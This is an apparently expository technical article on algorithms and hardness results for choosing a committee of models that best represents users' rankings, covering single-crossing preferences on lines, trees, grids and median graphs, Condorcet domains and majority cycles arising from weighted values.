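Constantinescu and Elkind found a faster method for large committees by treating the problem as a search for a minimum-weight path. The path runs through points numbered 0 to n, with one before the first voter, one between each pair of neighbours, and one after the last voter. An arc from point i to point j stands for the block of voters i + 1 to j. Its weight, ω(i, j), is the block's total misrepresentation under the single candidate that suits it best. A division into k blocks is then a path of k arcs from 0 to n, and the path with the lowest total weight gives the best committee.

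With five users and two blocks, there are four paths to compare. Cutting the line after the first, second, third or fourth user gives a total of 12.8, 10, 8 or 12.2, respectively. The lowest total is best, so the best cut is again after the third user.

The arc costs have a helpful regularity, the concave Monge property:

ω(i, j) + ω(i+1, j+1) ≤ ω(i, j+1) + ω(i+1, j).

The left side is the total cost of two overlapping blocks. The right side is the total cost when the same voters are split into one long block and a shorter block nested inside it. In the example, the overlapping blocks of users 1 to 4 and users 2 to 5 cost 12.2 + 12.8 = 25, while the nested blocks of users 1 to 5 and users 2 to 4 cost 17.2 + 10.2 = 27.4.

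This property follows from single-crossing. Suppose b is the best candidate for the long block and a is the best for the short one. If the voters at both ends of the long block prefer b to a, then everyone between them does too, so b serves the short block at least as well as a does. Assigning b to both overlapping blocks then gives no more total dissatisfaction than the nested pair. Otherwise, at least one end voter prefers a, and we can assign a to the overlapping block that includes this voter and b to the other. The total dissatisfaction of the middle voters stays the same, and the end voter who moved from b to a is no more dissatisfied than before.

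The property saves time because it limits where the last block can start. If a later starting point is at least as good as an earlier one for some stretch of the line, it remains so as the stretch grows, so the algorithm can discard the earlier one. Aggarwal, Schieber and Tokuyama (1994) use this property in a method that adds a fixed penalty to each arc and finds the path with the lowest total weight, whatever its number of arcs. Raising the penalty leads to fewer arcs, so a binary search over penalties finds the best path with k arcs.

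For Borda scores, the algorithm runs in O(nm log(nm)) time, only slightly more than the time needed to read the table of scores. For whole-number scores up to U, it takes O(nm log(nU)) time. A different path algorithm handles arbitrary scores in nm · 2^O(√(log k · log log n)) time, which improves on O(nmk) once k is at least proportional to log n. Constantinescu and Elkind had in mind applications where k can be large, such as choosing films for an aeroplane. A developer who keeps five or ten models gains little, since the simpler algorithm is already fast enough.

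The Monge property also guarantees diminishing returns, so each additional member improves the best possible score by no more than the previous one did, as happened in the example. A developer can therefore stop as soon as the next model would add less than it costs to run. Without single-crossing, stopping then could be a mistake. Suppose nine users fall into three groups of three, each group has a model that only its members approve of, and a fourth model has four supporters, at least one from each group. The best committees of one, two and three models then satisfy four, six and nine users, so the third model adds more than the second.

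Single-peaked preferences allow a similar speed-up. In *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) represent a committee as a path through the chosen candidates, and the arc weights also have the concave Monge property. Their algorithm runs in nearly linear time, and they argue that it is probably the better choice when preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing.

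*Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) uses this algorithm to summarise a single-crossing electorate by a few rankings. It treats the voters' rankings as the candidates and measures misrepresentation by the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. This number grows with distance along the line of voters, so the voters' preferences over these candidates are single-peaked. The same approach would suit a developer whose candidates are the users' personal reward models.

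### The worst-off user, and pairs that cross more than once

To find the best committee for the worst-off user, Constantinescu and Elkind replace the plus sign in the first equation with a maximum. Each entry then records the highest misrepresentation in its stretch of the line, and the running time is still O(nmk). In the example, the committee of B and C still ties for best with the committee of B and D.

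The path method adds up arc weights, so it needs a different adjustment. The developer can choose a limit on misrepresentation and score each candidate 0 for a voter if its misrepresentation of that voter is within the limit, and 1 otherwise. A committee with a total score of 0 keeps every voter's misrepresentation within the limit. A binary search finds the lowest limit for which such a committee exists, in O(nm log(n) log(nm)) time overall.

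*Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* (2022) relaxes the single-crossing condition by letting each pair of candidates swap up to twice, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this case. The users represented by one committee member may then stand on both sides of those represented by another, but the two groups can't alternate a, b, a, b along the line, because that would take three swaps. A dynamic program can therefore still split the line into smaller problems. If each pair may swap three times, the problem is NP-hard again, according to the survey by Elkind and colleagues.

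### Finding the order of the users

All these algorithms require the order of the voters. In the example, the weights give this order. A developer who has only the users' rankings can recover it by counting the pairs of candidates on which two users disagree, a number known as the Kendall tau distance. On a single-crossing line, a pair that has swapped never swaps back, so the distance between two users is the sum of their distances to any user between them. The first and third users in the example disagree on two pairs, the third and fourth on four, and the first and fourth on all six. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the third user belongs between the other two.

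Elkind and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It starts with two users whose rankings differ and calculates everyone else's distance from both. It then compares the three distances between each other user and the starting two. If the largest equals the sum of the other two, the two users farthest apart belong on the outside and the third belongs between them. If it doesn't, the preferences are not single-crossing. The algorithm then sorts the users by their distance from the first starting user, treating distances on one side as negative, and checks that the distances add up along the whole line. This takes O(nm log m) time. The order is unique, except that the line can be reversed and users with identical rankings can swap places, neither of which affects which committee is best.

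*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives a simpler and slightly faster test, which runs in O(nm√(log m)) time. When the preferences are not single-crossing, the method can also find a small group of users whose preferences prove it.

Such a group never needs more than four users. One possible pattern is the clash over reply lengths, in which four users split into two halves in two incompatible ways. The only other pattern involves three users, each of whom disagrees with the other two about some pair of models. None of the three can stand between the other two in the line, because the order of some pair would then switch twice. Three users who rank three models abc, bca and cab fit this pattern, so no sample that includes them is single-crossing. Their rankings also form a majority cycle, since two of the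 three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Single-crossing preferences never produce such a cycle. When the number of users is odd, the ranking of the user in the middle of the line agrees with the majority on every pair.

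## Extending the result to trees, grids and median graphs

Suppose four users rank four models acbd, abcd, abdc and bacd. Each of the other rankings differs from the second user's, abcd, by one swap of neighbouring models. None of those three users can be placed between the other two on a line, because each orders some pair of models differently from both of the others. But all four users fit on a tree with the second user at the centre, connected to each of the other three, because no pair of models then swaps more than once along any path. Elkind and colleagues use this example to show that trees allow preferences that lines rule out. A developer might see this pattern if users broadly agree on what a good assistant is like and the exceptions differ from the consensus in unrelated ways.

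### From lines to median graphs

Lines, trees, grids and hypercubes are all median graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. It is a median graph if, for any three vertices, exactly one vertex lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. That vertex is their median. On a line, the median is the middle vertex, and on a tree it is the vertex where the paths between the three meet. On a grid, it is in the middle one of their three rows and the middle one of their three columns, so the median of (1, 1), (2, 5) and (4, 3) is (2, 3). The vertices of a hypercube are strings of zeros and ones, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one place, and the median takes the majority value in each place. A triangle is not a median graph, because no corner lies on a shortest path between the other two.

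Preferences are single-crossing on a median graph if we can place one voter at each vertex so that the voters along every shortest path are single-crossing in that order. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences*, proved that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to work with. For every pair of candidates a and b, the voters who prefer a to b must form a convex set, meaning one that contains every shortest path between its members.

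Extending the result beyond lines is useful because people differ in more than one way. *The single-crossing property on a tree* (Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko, 2014) returns to the example of income tax. If the state subsidises families, voters with more children may want higher taxes than others on the same income, so income alone no longer determines the order of the voters.

The users who prefer a committee member to a given rival form a convex set. Those who prefer it to all its rivals form the intersection of these sets, which is also convex. Each member therefore serves one connected area of the graph, just as it served an unbroken block of the line, the property that made the problem easy there. The developer has to divide the graph into at most k such areas and choose a model for each. The difficulty depends on how many shapes the areas can take.

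Because every vertex must have a voter, a sample of users can lose the single-crossing structure by missing someone. In the opening example, the other three users are not single-crossing on any tree once the central user is removed. Clearwater and colleagues proved that the structure survives every possible removal of voters only when the tree is a line. On a tree, the developer can repair the gap by adding the missing ranking, which is the majority ranking of the three users around it. Adding this imaginary user doesn't affect which committee wins if the user is equally satisfied with every model. A sample of n users needs at most n − 2 such additions, one for each junction.

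### Trees

Clearwater and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for trees in their 2015 paper. It picks a starting voter and numbers the candidates in that voter's order of preference. The committee member the starting voter likes least serves either the whole tree or a piece separated from the rest by one cut. The algorithm tries every candidate and every cut for this piece, then solves the same problem for the remaining tree with one fewer committee member.

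The paper gave a running time of O(mn²k), assuming that only about n different remaining trees can arise, one for each cut. This is true on a line if we start from one end, because cutting a piece off the far end always leaves a shorter stretch with the same starting point. But on a tree, the algorithm can cut pieces from several branches, and each combination of cuts leaves a different remaining tree.

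Constantinescu and Elkind used a star to show that the number of remainders can grow exponentially. One user in the centre ranks n models in the order 1 to n. Each of the other n − 1 users ranks a different model from 2 to n first and otherwise keeps the same order. Each of these favourites adds a cut that removes only that user, so the algorithm has to consider every way of removing up to k − 1 of the outer users. With 1,001 users and a committee of ten, there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways. The original authors acknowledged the problem.

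The star is easy to solve by hand. Every user ranks model 1 first or second, and no model is the favourite of more than one user, so with Borda scores model 1 and any nine others form a best committee. The weakness was in the algorithm, and Constantinescu and Elkind found a different one that runs in O(nmk) time on every tree.

Their algorithm makes one user the root and works inwards from the tips of the branches. As on the line, it numbers the candidates in the root's order of preference. Along any path away from the root, each user is served by a committee member whose number is at least as high as that of the member serving the previous user. The algorithm keeps the same two tables as on the line, but the entries dp₁[v, ℓ, c] and dp₀[v, ℓ, c] cover user v and everyone beyond v. In dp₁, c serves v, while in dp₀ any of the ℓ members may serve v.

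A third table adds the branches at v one at a time. The entry dp₂[v, i, ℓ, c] covers v and only those branches from the i-th onwards, again with c serving v. If u is the first user on the i-th branch, this entry is the smaller of two values:

different member at u: min over t of { dp₀[u, t, c+1] + dp₂[v, i+1, ℓ−t, c] }

same member at u: min over t of { dp₁[u, t, c] + dp₂[v, i+1, ℓ−t+1, c] }

t is the number of members who serve users on the i-th branch. When c serves both u and v, we count it once on the branch and once in the rest, so the two numbers add up to ℓ + 1. The equations allow two separate branches to use the same candidate. The algorithm then counts that candidate twice, so the actual committee is smaller than the limit and still valid.

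Each entry involves up to k ways of sharing out the members, so the running time is at most O(nmk²). Constantinescu and Elkind removed the extra factor of k by observing that a branch never needs more members than it has users. Joining a branch of p users to a part with q users therefore takes about min(k, p) × min(k, q) steps per candidate.

When both parts have at most k users, this product counts the pairs of users with one in each part. Any two users come together in only one join, and these joins never produce a part with more than 2k users, so they take at most 2nk steps in total. For the larger joins, we can assign each part one token per user, up to a maximum of k, which gives at most n tokens at the start. Joining a part of more than k users to a part with q users removes min(k, q) tokens and takes k steps per token, so these joins take at most nk steps in total. The total for all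 m candidates is O(nmk), the same as for the simpler algorithm on the line.

With 1,000 users, 100 models and a committee of ten, this takes milliseconds once the developer knows the tree. The method that Elkind and colleagues list as the fastest for finding the tree takes O(m²n³) time, or about three hours at a billion steps a second.

Trees also allow less disagreement than they seem to. Each pair of models swaps across at most one edge, and at least one pair must swap between neighbours with different rankings. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tree can hold at most 191 different rankings, the same maximum as a line. Unlike a line, a tree lets the rankings branch.

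The result depends on arranging the users in a tree, not the models. If the models form a tree instead, and each user likes models less the further they are from that user's favourite, the preferences are called single-peaked on a tree. Elkind and colleagues report that finding the committee with the highest total score is then NP-hard, even with Borda scores. The problem becomes easy if the tree has few leaves or, with Borda scores, if all but a few of the models are leaves. Finding the committee that is best for the worst-off user is easy on any tree.

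### Grids

On a grid, every convex set is a rectangle, because the shortest paths between two users in different rows and columns fill the whole rectangle they span. For any two models, the users who prefer one and the users who prefer the other therefore form two rectangles that together make up the grid, so a single straight cut separates them. Each committee member serves the users who prefer it to every other member. This group is the overlap of several such rectangles and so is itself a rectangle, which is why Constantinescu and Elkind's rectangle lemma holds.

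The straight cut is also a severe restriction, because each comparison between two models must depend only on a user's row or only on their column. If rows stand for caution and columns for tone, no comparison can depend on both. But a grid can hold many more rankings than a tree. Twenty models form 190 pairs, which allow at most 190 cuts, so the largest possible grid has 96 rows and 96 columns, or 9,216 rankings.

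To choose a committee, the developer has to divide the grid into at most k rectangles. The natural method is to cut the grid in two with a straight line, then cut the parts in the same way until there are k rectangles. Constantinescu and Elkind conjecture that some best division can always be made this way when preferences are single-crossing on a grid. If so, a dynamic program can find one. For every rectangle within the grid and every number of committee members up to k, the program compares assigning one model to everyone in the rectangle, making the best vertical cut, and making the best horizontal cut. For each cut, it tries every way of dividing the members between the two sides.

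The running time is polynomial, though much longer than for a tree. For a grid with 30 rows and 30 columns, 100 models and a committee of ten, the paper's bound is about 7 × 10¹¹ steps, or 12 minutes at a billion steps a second. Constantinescu and Elkind note that calculating the cost of each rectangle more carefully would reduce the bound.

Some divisions into rectangles can't be made by repeated straight cuts. The smallest is a pinwheel of five rectangles, shown here with nine users and the model that serves each.

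| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | a | a | b |
| Centre | d | e | b |
| Bottom | d | c | c |

Any straight line across this grid cuts through one of the rectangles, but this pattern cannot occur when preferences are single-crossing. Models a and b both serve users in the top row, so only a vertical line can separate a's supporters from b's. The central user is on a's side of that line and so prefers a to b. By the same reasoning, this user prefers b to c, c to d, and d to a, a cycle that no ranking can contain.

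The same argument excludes larger copies of the pinwheel and its mirror image, which are the only divisions into five rectangles that straight cuts cannot produce. The conjecture therefore holds for committees of up to five models. In larger committees, several models can share an arm of the pinwheel, and the argument then fails.

Constantinescu and Elkind report a proof of the conjecture for committees of up to four models, and another for committees of any size if neighbouring users always disagree on at most one pair of models. They also checked by computer that the conjecture holds on grids of up to four by five with committees of up to five, and on some other small examples. These checks cover few of the larger committees in which a more complicated pinwheel could appear, and the 2021 paper left the general conjecture open.

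Without the conjecture, a developer can still match the best committee of k models by allowing more members. The best division into k rectangles has at most k − 1 different vertical edges inside the grid and at most k − 1 horizontal ones, so extending every edge across the whole grid produces at most k² smaller rectangles. Each smaller rectangle can keep the model of the rectangle it came from, so nobody is worse off, and straight cuts can now produce the division. Running the dynamic program with a limit of k² members therefore finds a committee at least as good as the best committee of k.

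A developer who wants to match the best committee of six models might have to keep 36. In a grid with d dimensions, the limit becomes k^d, so matching the best committee of three in five dimensions could take 243 models. This guarantee doesn't help a developer with only 100 candidates, because keeping all 100 would do at least as well as any committee.

### Which preferences fit a median graph

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle, however many voters hold each ranking. It is closed if it contains the majority ranking of every odd-sized group of voters whose rankings belong to it. In *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, Puppe and Slinko (2018) proved that the closed Condorcet domains are exactly the sets of rankings that are single-crossing on a median graph, with one ranking at each vertex.

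The link between majorities and medians is easiest to see with three voters. A ranking is "between" two others if it agrees with them on every pair of candidates they order the same way. When two of the three voters agree on a pair, they form a majority, so the majority ranking agrees with them. It is therefore between every two of the three rankings, which makes it their median. In the opening example, the majority ranking of the three outer users is abcd, the ranking of the user at the junction.

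The same idea works for larger groups. For each pair of candidates, consider the set of rankings in the domain that agree with the majority on that pair. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so any two of these sets overlap. The sets are convex, and if every three rankings in the domain have a median, convex sets that overlap in pairs all have a ranking in common. That ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

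To draw the graph, Puppe and Slinko join two rankings with an edge if no other ranking in the domain lies between them. The shape of the graph isn't enough to rule out majority cycles. The rankings abc, cab, cba and bca form a square, which is a median graph, yet three of them, abc, bca and cab, produce a majority cycle. In the square, abc is on a shortest path between cab and bca. This placement is not single-crossing, because cab and bca both put c above a, while abc puts a above c. Different domains can also share a graph, as *Coxeter Condorcet domains* (2026) notes in extending the theorem to other mathematical structures that resemble sets of rankings.

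A developer can test whether users' rankings form a Condorcet domain by checking three models at a time. The rankings fail the test if, for some labelling of the three as a, b and c, the orders abc, bca and cab all occur among the users, because one user with each order is enough to create a majority cycle. Conversely, if majorities of a group prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, then the first two majorities share at least one user, who ranks the models abc. The other two pairs of majorities likewise share users who rank them bca and cab.

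The six possible orders of three models form two cyclic groups, {abc, bca, cab} and {acb, cba, bac}. At least one order from each group must be missing, so at most four can occur. The test takes O(m³n) time for m models and n users. With 100 models there are 161,700 triples, and checking them for 1,000 users takes a fraction of a second.

A sample can fail this test without having a majority cycle. If one user ranks three models abc, another ranks them bca, and ten rank them cab, the ten decide every pairwise comparison and the majority ranking is cab. The sample still fails because all three orders occur, and the same orders in different proportions could produce a cycle. The test depends only on which rankings occur, not on how common they are.

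Any sample of rankings that forms a Condorcet domain, meaning that no odd group drawn from it produces a majority cycle, fits in a median graph. Puppe and Slinko proved that adding the majority ranking of an odd group never creates a cycle, so we can keep adding such rankings until the domain is closed under majority voting. With six models, a Condorcet domain can contain up to 45 of the 720 possible rankings, compared with 16 for single-crossing preferences on a line and 32 for single-peaked preferences. The rankings of users who weigh several values may still not form a Condorcet domain, because they can produce majority cycles.

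### Why avoiding cycles is not enough

Passing the triple test rules out majority cycles, but it doesn't make the best committee easy to find, as group-separable preferences show. Preferences are group-separable if every set of two or more candidates can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other, though voters can disagree about which group is better.

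For example, suppose models a and b are cautious and c and d are permissive, while a and c are formal and b and d are casual. Each user first decides whether they prefer cautious or permissive models, then chooses a tone separately for each group. A user who wants a cautious model to be formal may want a permissive one to be casual. These three independent choices produce eight rankings, one for each corner of a cube. The rankings pass the triple test because any three models include two from the same group, and the third never ranks between them.

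A longer chain of choices gives a hypercube. Each user ranks models a₁ to a_m by putting a_m first or last, then a_{m−1} first or last among the remaining places, and so on until only a₁ is left. For any two models, the user's choice about the higher-numbered one determines which ranks higher. Each pair's order therefore changes along only one dimension of the hypercube, so the preferences are single-crossing on it.

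Faliszewski, Karpov and Obraztsova proved in 2022 that the Chamberlin-Courant rule remains hard to compute for group-separable preferences. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof based on vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing k points in a network so that every link has a chosen point at one or both ends. In a version of this proof, a₁ is a neutral model and every other model is a point in the network. Each link is a user who ranks the two models at its ends above a₁ and all the others below it. If users are satisfied only by their top two models, a committee of k models satisfies every user exactly when it contains a vertex cover, so finding the best committee is also NP-hard.

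These users occupy only some of the hypercube's vertices, but the definition of single-crossing on a median graph requires a voter at every vertex. Filling the hypercube would take 2^(m−1) users, or more than 10²⁹ for 100 models. The problem would then be solvable in polynomial time, because there are only 2^m possible committees, about twice the number of users, and checking them all would take time polynomial in the size of this enormous input. So the proof alone does not settle whether the rule is hard to compute when every vertex has a voter.

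But we only need to add users until every three have their median among them, not fill the whole hypercube, and some networks need few additions. Suppose the network has no triangles. Vertex cover is still NP-hard, because replacing every link of a network with a chain of three links removes all triangles and increases the size of the smallest cover by exactly one for each original link. We add one user for each point, who ranks only that point's model above a₁, and one user who ranks a₁ first.

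The median of three users ranks a model above a₁ if at least two of them do. Each user ranks at most two models above a₁, so the median can rank three there only if the users are the sides of a triangle, and the network contains no triangles. If the median ranks two models above a₁, at least one of the three users ranks both there, so the median is the ranking of an existing user. If it ranks one model or none above a₁, it is the ranking of a user we have just added. The rankings are therefore a closed Condorcet domain, and they form a median graph with a user at every vertex. A network with 100 points and 300 links needs only 401 users.

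Every added user has a₁ in their top two, so a₁ satisfies all of them. It remains to decide whether k + 1 models can satisfy everyone. If the committee includes a₁, its other k models must form a vertex cover. If it leaves a₁ out, it must include the model for every point in the network, so k is large enough for a vertex cover to exist anyway. Finding the best committee is therefore NP-hard on median graphs in general, even with a user at every vertex.

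This answers a question that Constantinescu and Elkind left open in 2021, at least for approval scores. It doesn't settle the case of grids, because the user who ranks a₁ first has a neighbour for every point in the network, while a user in a two-dimensional grid has at most four. It also doesn't show what happens with Borda scores when every vertex has a user.

With group-separable preferences, the best committee can still be computed efficiently when the models fall into a shallow hierarchy. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm whose running time is proportional to 2^h, where h is the number of levels, and polynomial in everything else. If 64 models split evenly into halves at every level, there are six levels and 2^h is only 64. The hardness proof uses a long chain in which only one model splits off at a time, so h grows with the number of models and the algorithm takes exponential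 time.

Some preferences that allow majority cycles are easier to handle. Suppose users at both ends of a scale of caution prefer a model that takes a firm position to one that hedges, while users in the middle prefer the one that hedges. The order of this pair then swaps twice along the scale. *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* shows that preferences in which every pair swaps at most twice are the same as preferences that are single-crossing on a circle, where the supporters of either model in a pair occupy one unbroken arc. These preferences can produce any pattern of majorities, including any cycle. For example, the three rankings abc, bca and cab produce a cycle, and no pair can swap more than twice among three users.

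The best committee can still be computed in O(n³k²m) time. There is always one member whose users divide the line into gaps so that each other member's users lie within a single gap. The algorithm solves each gap separately. With 1,000 users (n), 100 models (m) and a committee of ten (k), the bound is about 10¹³ steps, or nearly three hours at a billion steps a second. Misra, Sonar and Vaidyanathan proved in 2017 that allowing a third swap makes the problem NP-hard.

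## Which many-valued preferences keep the structure and which lose it

In the five-user example, a user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of a model's scores on two values, helpfulness and harmlessness. Users may also care about other values, such as honesty or tact, so let d be the number of values.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use the same linear model and call it a simplifying assumption. Their voters are principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and they argue that linearity is more realistic for a few principles than for the human raters the model originally described. The weighted sum is therefore a first approximation of people's preferences.

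### Two values, or many values along one line

If there are two values and no weights are negative, we can rescale each user's weights to sum to one without changing their ranking of the models. A single number t, the weight on the first value, then describes each user. Satisfaction with each model is a straight line in t, as in the five-user example, so any two models swap places in the ranking at most once as t increases. Ordering the users by t therefore makes their preferences single-crossing, whatever the models' scores.

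The same proof works for any number of values if the users' weights all lie on one straight line, so that each user's weights are a blend of the same two lists. Suppose everyone puts a weight of 0.3 on honesty and divides the other 0.7 between helpfulness and harmlessness. Users then differ only in how they divide the 0.7, so the algorithm for a line finds the best committee.

Users' preferences are guaranteed to be single-crossing for every pool of models only if their weights lie on a line. If three users' weights don't, then for any three satisfaction levels we choose, some model gives those levels to the three users, because its scores only have to solve three independent linear equations. We can therefore find three models that these users rank abc, bca and cab. These rankings form a majority cycle, so they aren't single-crossing. Users whose weights don't lie on a line may still have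 single-crossing preferences over a fixed pool, but a developer who plans to add models can't count on this.

Part of the structure survives with any number of values. If two users both prefer a to b, so does every user whose weights are a blend of theirs, because a blend of two positive numbers is positive. Economists call such preferences intermediate. *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978) studies what they imply for voting. In a committee, the weights of the users who prefer one member to all the others therefore form a convex region. *Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2024) shows that this property essentially amounts to a flat boundary between the supporters of any two options.

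Beyond one dimension, however, there is usually no middle user. Grandmont proved that a user's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair if every flat cut through that user's weights divides the population in half, as Demange (2011) explains in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*. The median user on a line meets this condition, but hardly any user in a plane does. Suppose the weights of four users form a square and a fifth user is at the centre. Any line through the centre that misses the corners leaves two of them on each side, so the fifth user meets the condition. But if one corner user moves slightly along a side of the square, some line close to the centre has three of the corner users on one side and only the fourth and the fifth user on the other. Demange notes that a change in one person's preferences is typically enough to produce majority cycles.

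### A cycle from three values

Here are three models scored on three values.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness ranks the three options ABC. One who cares only about harmlessness ranks them BCA, and one who cares only about honesty ranks them CAB. These rankings form a majority cycle.

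Clearwater and colleagues proved that preferences on a median graph never produce such a cycle, so the three users don't fit on a line, a tree, a grid or any other median graph. Adding more users wouldn't change this, because these three rankings would still be there.

The cycle can also arise among users who care about all three values. A scores one point higher than B on helpfulness and on honesty, but two points lower on harmlessness. If the weights sum to one, a user therefore prefers A to B whenever their weight on harmlessness is below one third. Similarly, users prefer B to C if their weight on honesty is below one third, and C to A if their weight on helpfulness is. Three users with the almost identical weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) therefore rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB. Changing every score by less than half a point also leaves the rankings of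 the three single-value users intact, because each has a gap of one point between neighbouring models.

A large and varied population can have the same cycle. Each user's weights on the three values sum to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle with a corner for each value. If users are spread evenly over the triangle, then for each value, five ninths of them (about 56%) give it a weight below one third. Majorities of about 56% therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

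*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions on how voters are spread, no alternative can win a 64% majority against the average voter's favourite. This helps a developer defend a single compromise model, but it doesn't remove the majority cycle, which rules out a median graph.

With three values, three models can produce a cycle if some mix of positive weights makes a user equally satisfied with all three and the models' scores don't lie on one line. In the example, equal weights are such a mix, because each model's scores add up to 3. When both conditions hold, the boundaries between the three pairs of models all cross at that mix, and all six rankings occur around it. If the boundaries cross outside the triangle or never cross, at most four rankings occur, and they can't form a cycle.

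This check suggests that cycles will be common. If models' scores on the three values are independent and normally distributed, a quarter of all triples can produce a cycle, or 30 of the 120 triples in a pool of ten. Trade-offs make cycles more likely. If every model has the same total score, so that a gain on one value always means a loss on another, a user who weights the values equally is indifferent between all the models, and every triple whose scores don't lie on a line can produce a cycle. Cycles are less likely if users largely agree. In the example, if every user puts more than a third of their weight on helpfulness, they all prefer A to C and the cycle disappears.

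### Users who dislike what others like

Two values are enough for a cycle if weights can be negative. Suppose models A, B and C score (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0) on humour and detail. One user likes humour and doesn't care about detail, with weights (1, 0), and ranks them ABC. Another dislikes humour and likes detail, with weights (−1, 1), and ranks them BCA. A third dislikes detail and doesn't care about humour, with weights (0, −1), and ranks them CAB.

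When only two values matter, preferences are single-crossing if everyone likes one of the values, even if users disagree about the other. Suppose all users like accuracy, but some like humour and others dislike it. We can rescale each user's weights so that their weight on accuracy is one. Users then differ only in their weight on humour, so their preferences are single-crossing. Freedman's simulated annotators, who represent three centuries, show a similar pattern. The average weight on care is positive in every group, while the average weight on equality ranges from −1.0 for sixteenth-century traditionalists to 1.2 for twenty-first-century progressives. If only care and equality mattered, users with these average weights would have single-crossing preferences.

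The best committee is still easy to find when users disagree about the direction of both values. We can arrange the users around a circle by the direction of their weights. For each pair of models, the users who prefer one fill half the circle, and those who prefer the other fill the opposite half. Their preferences are therefore two-crossing, so we can use the algorithm for two-crossing preferences.

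The same algorithm works for three values if the users' weights lie on a convex curve, because a straight boundary crosses such a curve at most twice. The weights could form such a curve if users range from cautious to permissive and those in the middle care most about a third value, such as nuance.

### How many rankings the weights allow

Ten models form 45 pairs, and a boundary for each pair separates the users who prefer one model from those who prefer the other. Two users rank the models the same way if no boundary runs between them, so the number of possible rankings equals the number of regions the boundaries create. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) uses the same geometry to count the possible rankings of training data.

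With two values, the boundaries are points on a line, and 45 points make at most 46 regions. With three values, the boundaries are lines in the triangle of weights. Each line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses. There are 990 pairs of lines, so there are at most 1 + 45 + 990 = 1,036 regions. With four values, the boundaries are planes, and the 14,190 triples of planes add to that count, giving at most 15,226 regions.

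The limits for three and four values are slightly too high because the boundaries aren't independent. A user who is indifferent between a and b and between b and c must also be indifferent between a and c, so those three boundaries always meet together. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formula that takes this into account. If Q(m, f) is the greatest possible number of rankings of m options when f numbers describe each user, then

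Q(m, f) = Q(m − 1, f) + (m − 1) Q(m − 1, f − 1),

with Q(1, f) = Q(m, 0) = 1. They state it for people who rank objects by distance, but it also holds for weighted sums. With d values, f is d − 1, because the weights sum to one.

| Values | Limit from counting boundaries | Exact maximum for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1,036 | 916 |
| 4 | 15,226 | 10,366 |
| 10 | – | 3,628,800 |

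With ten values and ten models, every ranking is possible. For example, if each model scores 1 on a different value and 0 on the rest, a user's weights can put the models in any order. The weighted-sum model therefore restricts preferences only when there are fewer values than models.

The restriction makes it easier to learn a user's ranking. One hundred models scored on three values allow about 12 million rankings, so identifying one takes at least 24 yes-or-no answers, compared with at least 525 without any structure. In Jamieson and Nowak's method, the user compares two models only if earlier answers don't already settle the comparison. On average, the number of questions grows only with the number of values times the logarithm of the number of models. If the developer picks pairs at random, the user has to compare almost all 4,950 of them. The developer must know the models' scores to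 use the method. The basic version also assumes that the user never answers inconsistently, but Jamieson and Nowak give another version that tolerates errors.

### Why three values make the best committee hard to find

Having few possible rankings doesn't make the best committee easy to find. To see why, we can place users and models in a plane and let satisfaction fall with the square of the distance between them. For a user at (u₁, u₂) and a model at (p₁, p₂), satisfaction is

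−(u₁ − p₁)² − (u₂ − p₂)² = 2u₁p₁ + 2u₂p₂ − (p₁² + p₂²) − (u₁² + u₂²).

The last bracket is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which committee is best. The rest is a weighted sum of three scores, p₁, p₂ and −(p₁² + p₂²), with weights 2u₁, 2u₂ and 1. The weights are non-negative if we place everyone above and to the right of the origin. We can also make the weights sum to one and adjust the models' scores to compensate, since two of the three weights remain free. Choosing a committee for users with three values is therefore at least as hard as choosing one in the plane.

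The problem in the plane is NP-hard. Suppose some of the points where lines cross on squared paper are marked, and each marked point has one user and one model. A user has zero dissatisfaction if the model at their point is on the committee, and at least 1 otherwise, since the nearest other model is at least one square away. With n points and a committee of k, total dissatisfaction is therefore at least n − k. It equals n − k only if every marked point is on the committee or next to a point that is. Deciding whether k points can achieve this is the dominating set problem, which Clark, Colbourn and Johnson proved NP-hard for such grids in 1990. An algorithm that always found the best committee quickly would also solve that problem quickly.

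Approval ballots don't make the problem easier. Godziszewski, Batko and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Approval-Based Committee Rules for 2D-Euclidean Elections*, proved that finding a winning committee in the plane is NP-hard even if every voter approves of all candidates within the same distance. Their proof for the Chamberlin-Courant rule uses equal discs that may touch but not overlap. A candidate sits at the centre of each disc, and a voter at each point where two discs touch approves of both candidates. Extra voters bring every candidate's support up to three. A committee of k candidates then satisfies 3k voters only if no two of their discs touch, and deciding whether k such discs exist is NP-hard for these arrangements.

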